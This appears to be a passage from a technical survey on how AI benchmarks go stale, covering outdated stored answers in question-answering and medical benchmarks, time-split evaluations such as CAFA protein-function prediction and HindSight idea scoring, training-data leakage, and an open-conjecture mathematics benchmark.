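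The other two measures give a better estimate. The misleading rate counts the drifted questions on which a model gives the current answer, and EMR − TAG counts those on which it gives the stored one. Together they give a lower limit:

$$\text{DDS} \ge 2\,\text{EMR} - \text{TAG}$$

For yes/no questions, this limit is close to an equality because any answer must match one of the two. The eight models' results imply a drift score between 26% and 30% for BoolQ, and GPT-4o-mini's results imply at least 35% for Natural Questions. Both published scores are identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same set, so someone probably copied the wrong row. SelfAware's published score is about one point below the limit, but the limit is slightly inexact because an automatic judge decides which answers match, so the gap is too small to suggest the same mistake.

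With these corrections, the share of time-sensitive answers that had changed ranges from about a quarter to a third or more across the question sets, and the claim that BoolQ had aged far more than the others no longer holds. The misleading rates and alignment gaps don't depend on the faulty figures. The alignment gap is positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, so the models usually agreed better with current answers than with the stored ones.

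BoolQ's supporting passages can also become outdated. Including the passage changed the gap from +2.7 to −12.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from +4.4 to −14.9 for GPT-4o-mini. A maintainer who corrects only the answers will therefore leave in passages that support the old answers.

### The reviewers' objections

In a public review of *When Benchmarks Age*, one reviewer multiplied the share of time-sensitive questions in each benchmark by its drift score to find how much of the whole benchmark was out of date. The results were 0.8% for TriviaQA, 2.5% for Natural Questions, 3.2% for SelfAware, 7.2% for TruthfulQA and 8.8% for BoolQ. With the corrected drift scores, the results would be about 4% for BoolQ and 3.6% or more for Natural Questions.

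The team replied that this calculation understates the bias, because only time-sensitive questions can suffer from it and models lose up to 24% of the marks on those. Both points are valid, but the reviewer's figure is more relevant to a model's overall score. Replacing the stored answers would raise GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy by about 3 points on TruthfulQA, 1.3 on Natural Questions and 0.2 on TriviaQA. Evaluators can ignore this when comparing two models ten points apart, but it could change the order of models with close scores near the top of a benchmark. To test whether a model's knowledge is current, only the time-sensitive questions are relevant.

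Reviewers also objected that every stage relied on language models, with little human checking. The team cited samples in which the models were 90% accurate at finding time-sensitive questions, 89.5% at retrieving answers and 97% at matching them. The retrieval figure, which comes from 105 questions, is the most worrying because an error rate of about 10% is large relative to a drift score of 30%. If the errors fell mainly on questions whose stored answers were still right, they could account for about a third of the apparent drift.

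Retrieval errors could also hide drift. The instructions for judging evidence were lenient for an audit of outdated facts. They told the model to accept information even if it was "not the most recent", and to reject old information only if it was more than a decade out of date and not identified as such. The human checkers agreed moderately (a kappa of about 0.6), which adds to the doubt about the results.

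The area chair objected in the summary that the paper offered no remedy. The team replied that a short paper could reasonably diagnose a problem without solving it. One reviewer had also questioned the cost of retrieval, which the team put at $49.53 for the 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions, or about six cents each, nearly all of it search fees. That figure excludes human checking, which the reviewers wanted more of.

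### Answers that changed and answers that were always wrong

Another limitation of the drift score is that it compares the stored answer only with today's, so it does not distinguish outdated answers from those that were wrong from the start. A possible example is BoolQ's question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service, for which the stored answer is "yes". The team's reply to the reviewers presents this answer as outdated, but the supporting passage describes a paid version without adverts. This suggests that a free version existed at the time, so the stored answer may never have been right.

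Medical question sets contain clearer cases. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, because the stored answer was the ninth nerve when the correct answer is the fifth, an error that did not involve new research. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from four medical sets and found questions that nobody could answer as written, including one that refers to a missing summary.

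To tell whether a benchmark answer has gone stale or was always wrong, an auditor needs the correct answer for the release date as well as for today. If the answer has gone stale, scores from before the change remain valid for their date, but if it was always wrong, every score that used it needs correcting.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a low-effort method to find benchmark answers that might be wrong. They took the medical questions that all twelve of their main models got wrong and flagged those on which at least eight models chose the same alternative. The method can't show whether the benchmark's answer is outdated or was always wrong. It will also miss an outdated answer if the models learned the same old fact, which is likely soon after a guideline changes.

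### Medical answers that new evidence overturned

Medical reviews provide a dated record of changing answers. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 reviews from Cochrane, which pools research on medical questions and updates its reviews as evidence accumulates. A language model turned each review's abstract into a question and a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them, about a third. Two annotators checked all 512 by hand.

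One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2011 review concluded that better trials were needed, and the 2019 review found that the antibiotics may help a little. This was the most common kind of change, from too little evidence to a definite verdict. The older verdict correctly described the evidence in 2011.

Vladika and colleagues scored eight models against both the outdated and the latest verdicts. GPT-4o beat Llama 3.3 on the outdated verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 34.1 against 26.7, and lost on the latest ones, 31.1 against 34.1. The order reversed, but choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would score about 33 on either version. The researchers also conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, because the models gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of the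 questions, and random choice would do so for 33%.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence of harm from stale answers. They had experts check parts of MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark, against the latest guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. For the main type of liver cancer, whose guideline is updated one to three times a year, 92.2% of the questions still matched the guideline. For the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline is updated four to six times a year, only 43.8% did. A benchmark's age is therefore a poor guide to how stale it is, since parts of the same benchmark can go out of date at very different rates.

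They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines, with questions that ask it to match several patients to a shared list of answers. Its score on the largely outdated lung-cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. On lung-cancer cases from their own up-to-date benchmark, its score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. On MedGUIDE's liver-cancer questions, whose answers are mostly still correct, it rose from 63.1% to 82.1%.

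This result would be expected if responses based on newer knowledge were marked wrong under the outdated answers. However, the two lung-cancer tests contain different questions, so the type of task could explain part of the difference. Scoring the same responses against corrected answers would have been a more direct test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the outdated lung-cancer questions. Only 43.8% of the stored answers still agree with the guideline, so the model matched an outdated answer on at least 41% of the questions. It may have learned the older guideline or seen the benchmark. Either way, a high score on those questions is poor evidence that its advice is current.

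Many revisions are also more complex than replacing one answer with another. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, catalogued 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations and sorted them into 12 types. Some add a recommendation, alter a dose, widen or narrow the group of patients, or keep the treatment but change how strongly the guideline recommends it. A benchmark that stores only the name of a treatment can miss such changes, because the name stays the same when the group of patients who should receive it changes.

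### Answers with dates attached

The simplest repair is to store a period of validity with each answer. An entry then has the form $(a, f, u)$, where $a$ is the answer, $f$ the first day on which it was right and $u$ the day on which it stopped being right. The answer counts as correct on date $t$ if

$$f \le t < u.$$

For the president of the United States, the entries would include George W. Bush, from 20 January 2001 to 20 January 2009, and Barack Obama, from then until 20 January 2017. The evaluator must still choose the date $t$. Using the assessment date tests whether a user would get a correct answer today, while using the model's training cutoff tests whether it learned what was true when its data ended. A model can pass the second test but fail the first if the answer changed after its cutoff.

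Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, put the date in the question, for example by asking who was president on 11 July 2007, so the correct answer doesn't change. They took facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations from Wikidata, a public database, with 31 December 2024 as the latest date. Building the dataset took a good deal of manual work. Wikidata's records for footballers on loan were so unreliable that the team took career dates from a sports site instead. They also updated missing entries by hand and looked up when countries and companies came into existence, so that they could ask about dates with no valid answer.

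Dated questions also test whether a model can match facts to dates, because a model may know every president and still confuse when each one served. GPT-4o answered 72.0% of the questions about a specific day correctly, but only 57.3% when the question came with a paragraph about a later period. With the same addition, the accuracy of Phi-4, a smaller model, fell from 47.8% to 10.0%. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with dates more than missing knowledge. Dated questions can also leak into training data, which is one reason some benchmarks replace their questions every month.

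*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) applies a similar idea to medicine, using multiple-choice questions based on differences between successive guidelines. Zeng and colleagues report that models struggle with historical recommendations and answer inconsistently across time, and that letting them search does not fully solve the problem.

### Old answers kept beside new ones

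When an answer changes, a maintainer can keep the old one and label it as outdated, so that a scorer can distinguish a model that gives an outdated answer from one that invents an answer. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *HOH* by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Their benchmark has 96,124 questions, each with a current answer, at least one outdated answer and the sentences that support them. For example, when the basketball player Russell Westbrook changed teams, the Denver Nuggets became the current answer and the Los Angeles Clippers became an outdated one.

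Most Wikipedia edits don't change a fact, so most of the work is filtering. Software found 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. Simple rules removed about three quarters of them, including spelling corrections, and a small language model trained on 2,000 hand-labelled pairs removed most of the rest. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, processed the remaining pairs, about 134,000, and wrote questions with old and new answers from them. It also reviewed the results, and the team discarded a question after three failed attempts. Over the five months, the system also updated existing questions 5,129 times.

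The filtering model was correct on 96.8% of its test pairs, and human reviewers found that 99.2% of 500 finished questions had accurate answers. At that rate, the full set would contain about 770 questions with inaccurate answers, although four errors in the sample are too few for a precise estimate.

Checking the answer against its sentence also cannot catch an error in Wikipedia. Correcting a number that was always wrong produces the same pattern as a change in the fact, so the system may store the mistake as an answer that used to be true. The dates come from the monthly copies, so they show when Wikipedia changed, which may be long after the event. An evaluator who used them as dates of validity would give some answers the wrong period.

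### Errors that automatic updates introduce

Software that updates answers by searching the web has to choose between old and new pages, and Ouyang and colleagues found that outdated text can mislead a language model. Given one current passage and one irrelevant passage, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.2% of the questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4.1%. Adding one outdated passage lowered the correct share to 81.1% and raised the wrong or misleading share to 14.1%, even though every passage carried its last-modified date. An updating system that made this mistake would replace a correct stored answer with an outdated one.

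Favouring recent pages in the search reduced the chance of an outdated document appearing in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the chance of finding a current one from 87% to 70%. One likely reason is that a page nobody has edited for years can still be accurate.

Medical answers are harder to update because a model may recognise a revision but apply only part of it. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models the previous recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised 90.8% and fully incorporated 58.5%. Some incomplete responses had only minor omissions, but two clinicians who assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect. A maintainer who lets a model rewrite medical answers should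 therefore have an expert check the conditions attached to each answer, such as which patients it applies to.

A benchmark's answers can become outdated even when their sources are carefully recorded. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow. Each answer has a link to its source, the date of access, the sentence that supports it and the date the rule took effect. Software revisits the source and checks that the sentence is still there. Even so, Epstein had to correct an answer about acute rheumatic fever in October 2026 because it did not match the current guideline. This kind of check cannot detect a newer guideline published elsewhere if the old page keeps the same wording.

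Epstein had kept the models' replies, so correcting their scores on the plain question did not require running them again. The benchmark also tests each model with the relevant rule supplied. Those results could not be corrected from the saved replies because the models had been given the old rule, so Epstein marked that part of the question as unmeasured.

Frequent corrections can leave evaluators using different versions of the same benchmark. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes this problem with MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. Its maintainers have published several revisions with only brief notes on what changed. In an attempt to reproduce accuracies that Anthropic had reported for Claude, the results were much closer with the original version 1.0 than with version 1.2. The published scores were apparently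 still based on the old answers, even though corrected ones were available.

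## Evaluations that wait for later findings

The growth of the literature causes problems for the evaluations described so far, because it makes ideas look older and stored answers go out of date. A *time-split evaluation* uses that growth to score a system. The evaluator chooses a cutoff date, gives the system only material from before it, and compares the system's proposals with what researchers publish afterward. If a program with data up to January 2022 predicts that a certain protein binds to DNA, and a laboratory shows in 2024 that it does, the prediction counts as correct.

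Some evaluators collect the proposals now and score them against later findings. Nobody can look up the answers in advance, but the results may take years. Others choose a cutoff in the past and score the proposals against what has appeared since. This avoids the wait, but the test is fair only if the system knows nothing from after the cutoff, which is hard to guarantee for a language model.

### Literature-based discovery

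The approach is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood, but Swanson found none that connected the two findings. A small clinical trial in 1989 supported his proposal for one form of the syndrome.

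Computer scientists later automated the search for such missing links. They often tested a program by giving it papers from before 1986 and checking whether it found the link to fish oil. Passing this test was weak evidence, because there were only a few known cases and the developers knew the answers. *Time slicing*, which came into use in the 2000s, made larger tests possible. The evaluator splits a database of papers at some date and runs the program on the earlier part. A proposed link between two terms counts as correct if they first appear together in a later paper. This criterion is loose, because two terms can appear together in a study that found no connection between them.

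Biologists developed a similar test for predictions about genes and proteins. *Incorporating functional inter-relationships into protein function prediction algorithms* calls it "historical rollback". The study took the top 100 to 500 predictions for each type of function and counted how many a public database confirmed between February and September 2008.

### Predictions lodged before the experiments

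The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) is a competition, held every few years since 2010, for programs that predict what proteins do. *Community-Wide Evaluation of Computational Function Prediction* (Friedberg and Radivojac, 2017) describes how the organisers publish a large set of proteins with no experimentally confirmed function and give teams several months to upload predictions. The organisers then wait at least several more months while curators add new experimental results to public databases. Any protein in the set that gains a confirmed function during that time joins the test set.

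The predictions use the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary whose terms run from general to specific. A protein with the term "DNA binding" automatically has the broader term "nucleic acid binding". The vocabulary's three parts cover a protein's molecular function, the biological process it contributes to and its location in the cell.

Few of the target proteins gain a confirmed function in time for the assessment. In the first round, 866 of 50,000 did, or 1.7%. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* (Jiang, Oron and colleagues, 2016) reports that teams in the second round received 100,816 proteins in September 2013 and had to submit predictions by January 2014. By September 2014, 3,681 of these proteins had new experimental results. The organisers had already presented a preliminary analysis in July, and they note that the test set and the results depend on the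 assessment date they choose.

Proteins that nobody studied in the meantime don't affect any team's score. But a protein that laboratories have only partly studied may have a second function that nobody has confirmed yet, and a method that correctly predicts that function loses marks. Friedberg and Radivojac call this the "incomplete knowledge" or "open world" problem.

### How a score can rise without new predictions

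Suppose two methods predict functions for the same protein. Let $G$ be the set of functions a method predicts and $E$ the set that experiments have confirmed. *Precision* is the share of predictions that experiments have confirmed, and *recall* is the share of confirmed functions that the method predicted:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap E|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap E|}{|G| + |E|}$$

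The $F_1$ score combines precision and recall. In this invented example, a broad method predicts 20 functions and a cautious one predicts 8. Laboratories have confirmed 8 functions by the first assessment and 16 by the second.

| | Broad method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessment:** correct predictions | 6 of 20 | 5 of 8 |
| Precision | 30% | 63% |
| Recall | 75% | 63% |
| $F_1$ | 0.43 | 0.63 |
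| **Second assessment:** correct predictions | 12 of 20 | 7 of 8 |
| Precision | 60% | 88% |
| Recall | 75% | 44% |
| $F_1$ | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Precision rises for both methods although their predictions haven't changed. It can't fall as long as $G$ stays fixed and nobody withdraws a confirmed function. The cautious method's recall falls because the method predicted only two of the eight new functions, so the broad method overtakes it.

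In CAFA, teams give each prediction a score between 0 and 1, and the organisers evaluate each method at the threshold where it does best on average across the proteins. That threshold may change between assessments, so a different set of predictions may count even if the team's file is the same.

Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, worked out how much the $F_1$ score should change. If a method has the same recall on the new functions as on the old ones, the change is

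$$\Delta F_1 = F_1 \cdot \rho \cdot \frac{2\,\text{rc} - F_1}{2\,\text{rc} + F_1\,\rho}$$

where $\text{rc}$ is the recall and $\rho$ is the number of new functions divided by the number of old ones. For the broad method, with $F_1 = 0.43$, $\text{rc} = 0.75$ and $\rho = 1$, the formula gives the increase of 0.24 in the table. The change is never negative, because $F_1$ can't exceed twice the recall.

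Equal recall is an optimistic assumption, because a method trained on what biologists already know will probably do worse on what they find next. When the researchers halved the recall on new functions in their simulations, the effect on $F_1$ became much smaller. With recall halved in the example, the broad method would have predicted three of the eight new functions, and its score would have risen only to 0.50, still below the cautious method's.

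The 2014 study also rescored real predictions after more annotations had accumulated. It found that incomplete annotations can affect the results considerably, but concluded that the large evaluations of the time were still reliable. Friedberg and Radivojac, who help run CAFA and co-authored that study, also say the effect on CAFA has not been substantial. Critics reply that CAFA systematically underestimates precision by counting unconfirmed functions as errors. MouseFunc, an earlier competition on mouse genes, provides evidence for this. Its assessors checked 36 confident predictions that had counted as wrong and found support in the literature for around 60% of them.

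Both sides can be right. If every method loses about the same amount of measured precision, the scores are too low but the ranking is still correct. The ranking may be wrong when some methods make many more predictions than others, or when some are better at predicting functions that take longer to confirm.

### Longer waits and repeated scoring

*On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth round of CAFA, which compared 148 methods on 46,205 proteins after five years of new annotations, the longest wait so far. In the traditional settings, the rankings were stable over those years, which supports the organisers' view that a short wait is usually enough to rank methods.

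The rankings were less stable and performance was weaker in a new setting called "partial knowledge", which covers proteins that already had a confirmed function at the deadline and later gained another in the same part of the Gene Ontology. The earlier rounds left out such proteins, although they are the clearest cases of incomplete annotation, so the reassuring results from those rounds may not apply to them.

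The fifth round took place on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. According to *ProtBoost* (2024), which describes one of the leading entries, teams submitted predictions for 141,865 proteins without knowing which ones would be scored, and the final scores came four months after submissions closed. *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) also examines how the methods scored at intermediate releases of the database and on a strict set of unpublished annotations.

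Unpublished annotations matter because curators may add a result to the database after the deadline even though the experiment was published before it. A team that had read the paper, or used a language model trained on it, could then get credit for recalling the result rather than predicting it. The date a finding entered the database is therefore a poor substitute for its publication date.

Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) score methods continuously in *LAFA*. They argue that CAFA's usual wait of four to six months can be too short for anyone to confirm a method's correct predictions, so the method may be misjudged. Their server stores each method as a software package with no internet access. The annotation database has a new release about every eight weeks, and the server uses each one to score predictions from earlier releases. Users can then compare a method's results after four months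 and after eight. When a team retrains its method, the old version can stay on the server, which helps users see how much of an improvement comes from newer training data.

So far, the server has been tested on only 7,401 proteins, chosen because they had already gained experimental annotations between September 2025 and March 2026. These first evaluations are therefore retrospective, although the software can run future ones as real forecasts. Phan and colleagues also note that curators sometimes remove annotations that turn out to be wrong. This shrinks $E$, so a prediction can lose credit.

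Waiting longer doesn't solve every problem, because later findings are not a random sample of the truth. *A critical assessment of Mus musculus gene function prediction* reports that methods in MouseFunc scored very differently on newly annotated genes than on genes whose known functions the organisers had hidden. Half of the new annotations relied on similarity to other sequences or structures as evidence, compared with 9% of the hidden ones. Friedberg and Radivojac add that biomedical research favours functions related to human health, so a method that predicts those functions well will have more of its predictions confirmed.

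Evaluators can commission experiments instead of waiting for them. The third round of CAFA did this with laboratory screens that produced new annotations for hundreds of genes, according to *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*. In *Computationally Driven, Quantitative Experiments Discover Genes Required for Mitochondrial Biogenesis*, biologists used predictions to choose yeast genes to test for a role in building mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. They confirmed that 109 proteins have this role, and 56% of the predictions they tested were correct. Because they chose what to test, they could tell predictions that were wrong from those that nobody had tested yet.

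### Matching research ideas to later papers

Research ideas are harder to score than protein functions because they have no standard vocabulary. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compares machine-written ideas with 27,589 papers published between a June 2023 cutoff and December 2025. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For 100 of them, it started from a published paper and retrieved related work from before the cutoff. For the other 100, it received only the name of a topic.

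An embedding model called SPECTER2 turns each idea, and each paper's title and abstract, into a vector. For each idea, the software finds the 20 most similar papers and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. (This is 1 minus the cosine distance used in the nearest-paper measure.) Each paper $p$ has an impact score,

$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p),$$

where $\hat{c}(p)$ is its citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the pool gets 0 and the most cited gets 1. The term $v(p)$ is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 if it did not. The idea receives the highest impact score among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

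Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas from 1 to 10.

| | Ideas based on retrieved papers | Ideas based on a topic name |
|---|---|---|
| Share that matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Average number of matches | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Median HindSight score | 0.403 | 0 |
| Novelty, rated by Qwen3-32B | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Overall quality, rated by Qwen3-32B | 7.44 | 7.40 |

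Retrieval changed the HindSight score substantially but barely affected the rating of overall quality. Qwen3-32B gave higher novelty ratings to the ideas written without retrieval. Among the ideas based on retrieved papers, the novelty ratings had a rank correlation of −0.29 with the HindSight score, so ideas rated more novel were somewhat less likely to match influential later work. For the ideas written without retrieval, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never lead to real research.

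The correlation is too weak to establish that, and the design leaves room for other explanations. HindSight compares ideas only with later papers. An idea that restates a 2022 paper could score well by matching follow-up papers, even though a competent judge would rightly call it unoriginal. Comparing the ideas with papers from before the cutoff as well would show how often this happened. Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, may also have been trained on many of the later papers, which would have made ideas that matched them look familiar to it.

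### What counts as a match

The HindSight score depends heavily on the similarity threshold. SPECTER2 gives most pairs of AI texts a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98, so a small change in the threshold can admit or exclude many papers. Ideas based on retrieved papers score 1.1 times as high as the others at a threshold of 0.93, where nearly every idea has a match, and 3.8 times as high at 0.965. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the published ratio of 2.5.

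It is also unclear whether a match means that an idea anticipated a later paper. Jiang acknowledges that SPECTER2 mainly detects similarity of topic, and does not report having human readers check whether the matched papers contain the ideas. An idea that starts from a real paper will use the vocabulary of that paper's research area, so it may resemble later papers in the area without anticipating any of them. In one example, an idea for controlling image generators with adapters (small add-on networks) matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations, at a similarity of 0.977. A reader would need to check that the two proposals work in the same way before counting this as a successful forecast.

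A few AI papers with enormous citation counts also distort the impact score, because they push the rescaled counts of all the others close to zero. Suppose the most cited paper in the pool has 10,000 citations. A conference paper with 50 citations then scores $0.6 \times 0.005 + 0.4 = 0.403$, while a preprint with 1,000 citations scores only 0.06. The actual median for ideas based on retrieved papers was also 0.403. For a typical idea, the score therefore depends on little more than whether at least one similar paper appeared at a leading conference, and an idea with nine matches has more chances of that than one with three.

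### Ideas that nobody pursued

CAFA leaves out proteins that nobody studied, but HindSight gives an idea that nobody pursued the lowest possible score. Jiang concedes that such an idea may still be good, and that it may match a paper outside the 30-month window or the ten topics. The method also favours conventional ideas, because many researchers are likely to arrive at them. Jiang considers this a reasonable trade-off for measuring whether a system anticipates real research trends. This is fair if evaluators present the score as a measure of anticipation, but it doesn't justify treating an unmatched idea as a bad one.

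The study itself makes this mistake with the ideas it calls "overhyped", which the language model rated highly but which had low HindSight scores. It describes these ideas as scoring zero. However, 26 of them were based on retrieved papers, and only 19 of all the ideas based on retrieved papers had no match, so at least seven "overhyped" ideas resembled a later paper.

As with proteins, evaluators can have people test the ideas instead of waiting for someone to take them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a project that compared ideas from a language model with ideas from experts. Reviewers who read the written proposals expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. After researchers had carried out the ideas, the ratings were 4.13 for the AI ideas and 4.78 for the human ones. The final difference is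 not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point, so the safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their lead. Carrying out an idea takes far more work than matching it to a database, but it can show that the idea fails, which an absence of later papers cannot.

Some good ideas also go unrecognized for decades. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists took little notice until 1900. Tian and Liang cite research on delayed recognition as a reason not to judge novel work by short-term citations. A 30-month window will miss most such ideas, which may be the ones that matter most to anyone looking for originality.

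Citation counts make the problem worse, because papers from the end of the window have had little time to be cited. HindSight does not adjust for this, so a match to a paper from 2023 will usually score higher than a match to an equally good one from late 2025. An evaluator could compare each paper only with others from the same month, and score the stored ideas again every few years. The stable rankings in CAFA's fourth round are weak evidence that rankings of AI ideas would also be stable, because curators can record a protein's function as soon as an experiment confirms it, while an idea in AI first needs somebody to find it worth pursuing.

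### Systems that already know the "future"

A test with a cutoff in the past fails if the model was trained on later findings and can recall them. HindSight limits the retrieved papers to those from before June 2023, but Llama-3.3-70B has a training cutoff of December 2023. The model may therefore have trained on papers from the first six months of the answer key, so the gap between the two dates creates a risk of leakage, although Jiang describes it as a safety margin. IP-Adapter, the match with 1,397 citations, first appeared in August 2023, inside that gap. Papers from those months have also had the longest time to collect citations.

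The leak doesn't easily explain the gap between the two groups of ideas, since the same model wrote both. But it could have raised both scores, and retrieved papers may have helped the model recall the work that followed them. Jiang could check this without generating new ideas by removing all pre-2024 papers from the answer key and scoring the ideas again.

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) uses 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 to try to prevent leaks. A language model extracts each paper's research question, background, hypothesis and "inspirations", the earlier works whose ideas the authors combined to reach the hypothesis. Experts checked the extractions for 62 papers and found no major errors in 91.9% of them.

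In one task, a model receives the research question and has to find the inspirations among 75 papers. GPT-4o's final three choices included 45.7% of the true inspirations, compared with 4% for random choice. The benchmark also tests whether models can compose a hypothesis from the inspirations and rank competing hypotheses.

Using only papers from 2024 no longer keeps the answers out of current models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as a judge in an experiment described earlier, has a training cutoff of January 2026, a year after the last of these papers appeared. This does not prove that the model was trained on the papers or can recall them, but their dates no longer rule it out. The protection was incomplete even in 2025, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested, had training data up to April 2024, and some of the 2024 journal articles had probably been online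 as preprints in 2023.

Liu and colleagues expected this and designed the software to process newer papers as training cutoffs move forward. Evaluators could also use it to look for a leak, by testing a model on the papers from 2024 and on a new set published after its cutoff. If the two sets were equally difficult, a clearly higher score on the older papers would suggest that the model remembered some of the answers.

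## Benchmarks made of unsolved problems or newly written questions

Benchmark makers who want to keep answers out of training data, as ResearchBench tried to, have two main options. They can use unsolved problems, which have no known answers for a model to learn, or keep writing new questions and test each model only on those that appeared after its training cutoff.

Both protections weaken over time, because people solve open problems and later models train on questions that are new today. Open problems are much harder to replace than newly written questions. Programming contests produce new puzzles all the time, but nobody can write a substitute for a conjecture that mathematicians have studied for sixty years.

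### FrontierMath Erdős

The research group Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Erdős* in September 2026. Thomas Bloom had chosen its 68 conjectures in August from the 652 problems on his website that were then open, meaning that he knew of no solution to them. He wanted conjectures whose proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

A model answers by writing a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A program called Comparator confirms that the submission proves the exact statement in the benchmark and adds no extra assumptions. The scoring needs no novelty judge, because any valid proof of an unsolved conjecture is a new result. The proof may still use old ideas. Bloom and his co-author, Tom Adamczewski, point out that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem.

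Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Epoch AI first tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), while two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and other settings, which brought its total to five.

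| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Counts in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | no |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | yes |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | yes |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 | no |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 | no |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős left, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $N$ in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4} or {3, 5, 6, 7}. The powers of 2 give such a set with $N = 2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that $N$ can never be less than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra proved him wrong: however small a fraction $\varepsilon$ one picks, there are sets with

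$$N \le \varepsilon\, 2^n.$$

GPT-6 Astra found this disproof in the official run, but the disproof doesn't count toward its score because it cost $405, which is over the limit. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices during the run, so Epoch AI's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's actual prices turned out to be about twice as high.

Price changes can also affect scores when a benchmark's budget is set in dollars. If a developer halves its prices, $300 buys twice as much computation, so the same model may resolve more conjectures from the same list.

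The models are very unlikely to have recalled the five results from training data. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, and no model tested by 29 October had a published training cutoff later than June. On a first inspection, the six disproofs of problem 74 also used three distinct arguments, which would be odd if the model had memorised a single disproof.

By 29 October, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, leaving 51 open, according to the *FrontierMath Erdős* web page. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of mathematical results. Epoch AI updates the page by hand, so the page may be missing some solutions.

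### Removing the solved conjectures

In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the group expects solutions to reach training data eventually, because people will publish and discuss them. Its remedy is to drop every conjecture that somebody resolved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If $Q$ is the full list, $R(t)$ the conjectures resolved before date $t$, and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ the cutoffs of the models in the comparison, the shared list is

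$$Q' = Q \setminus R\big(\max(t_1, \dots, t_m)\big).$$

The latest cutoff among the tested models therefore determines which conjectures are removed for all of them. The rule has not removed any so far, because no tested model had a late enough cutoff, but evaluators can already predict its effect from the published results.

| Conjectures compared | GPT-6 Astra, official run | GPT-6 Astra, any attempt | Each of the other four models |
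|---|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The 63 left without its own five solutions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 51 open on 29 October | 0 | 0 | 0 |

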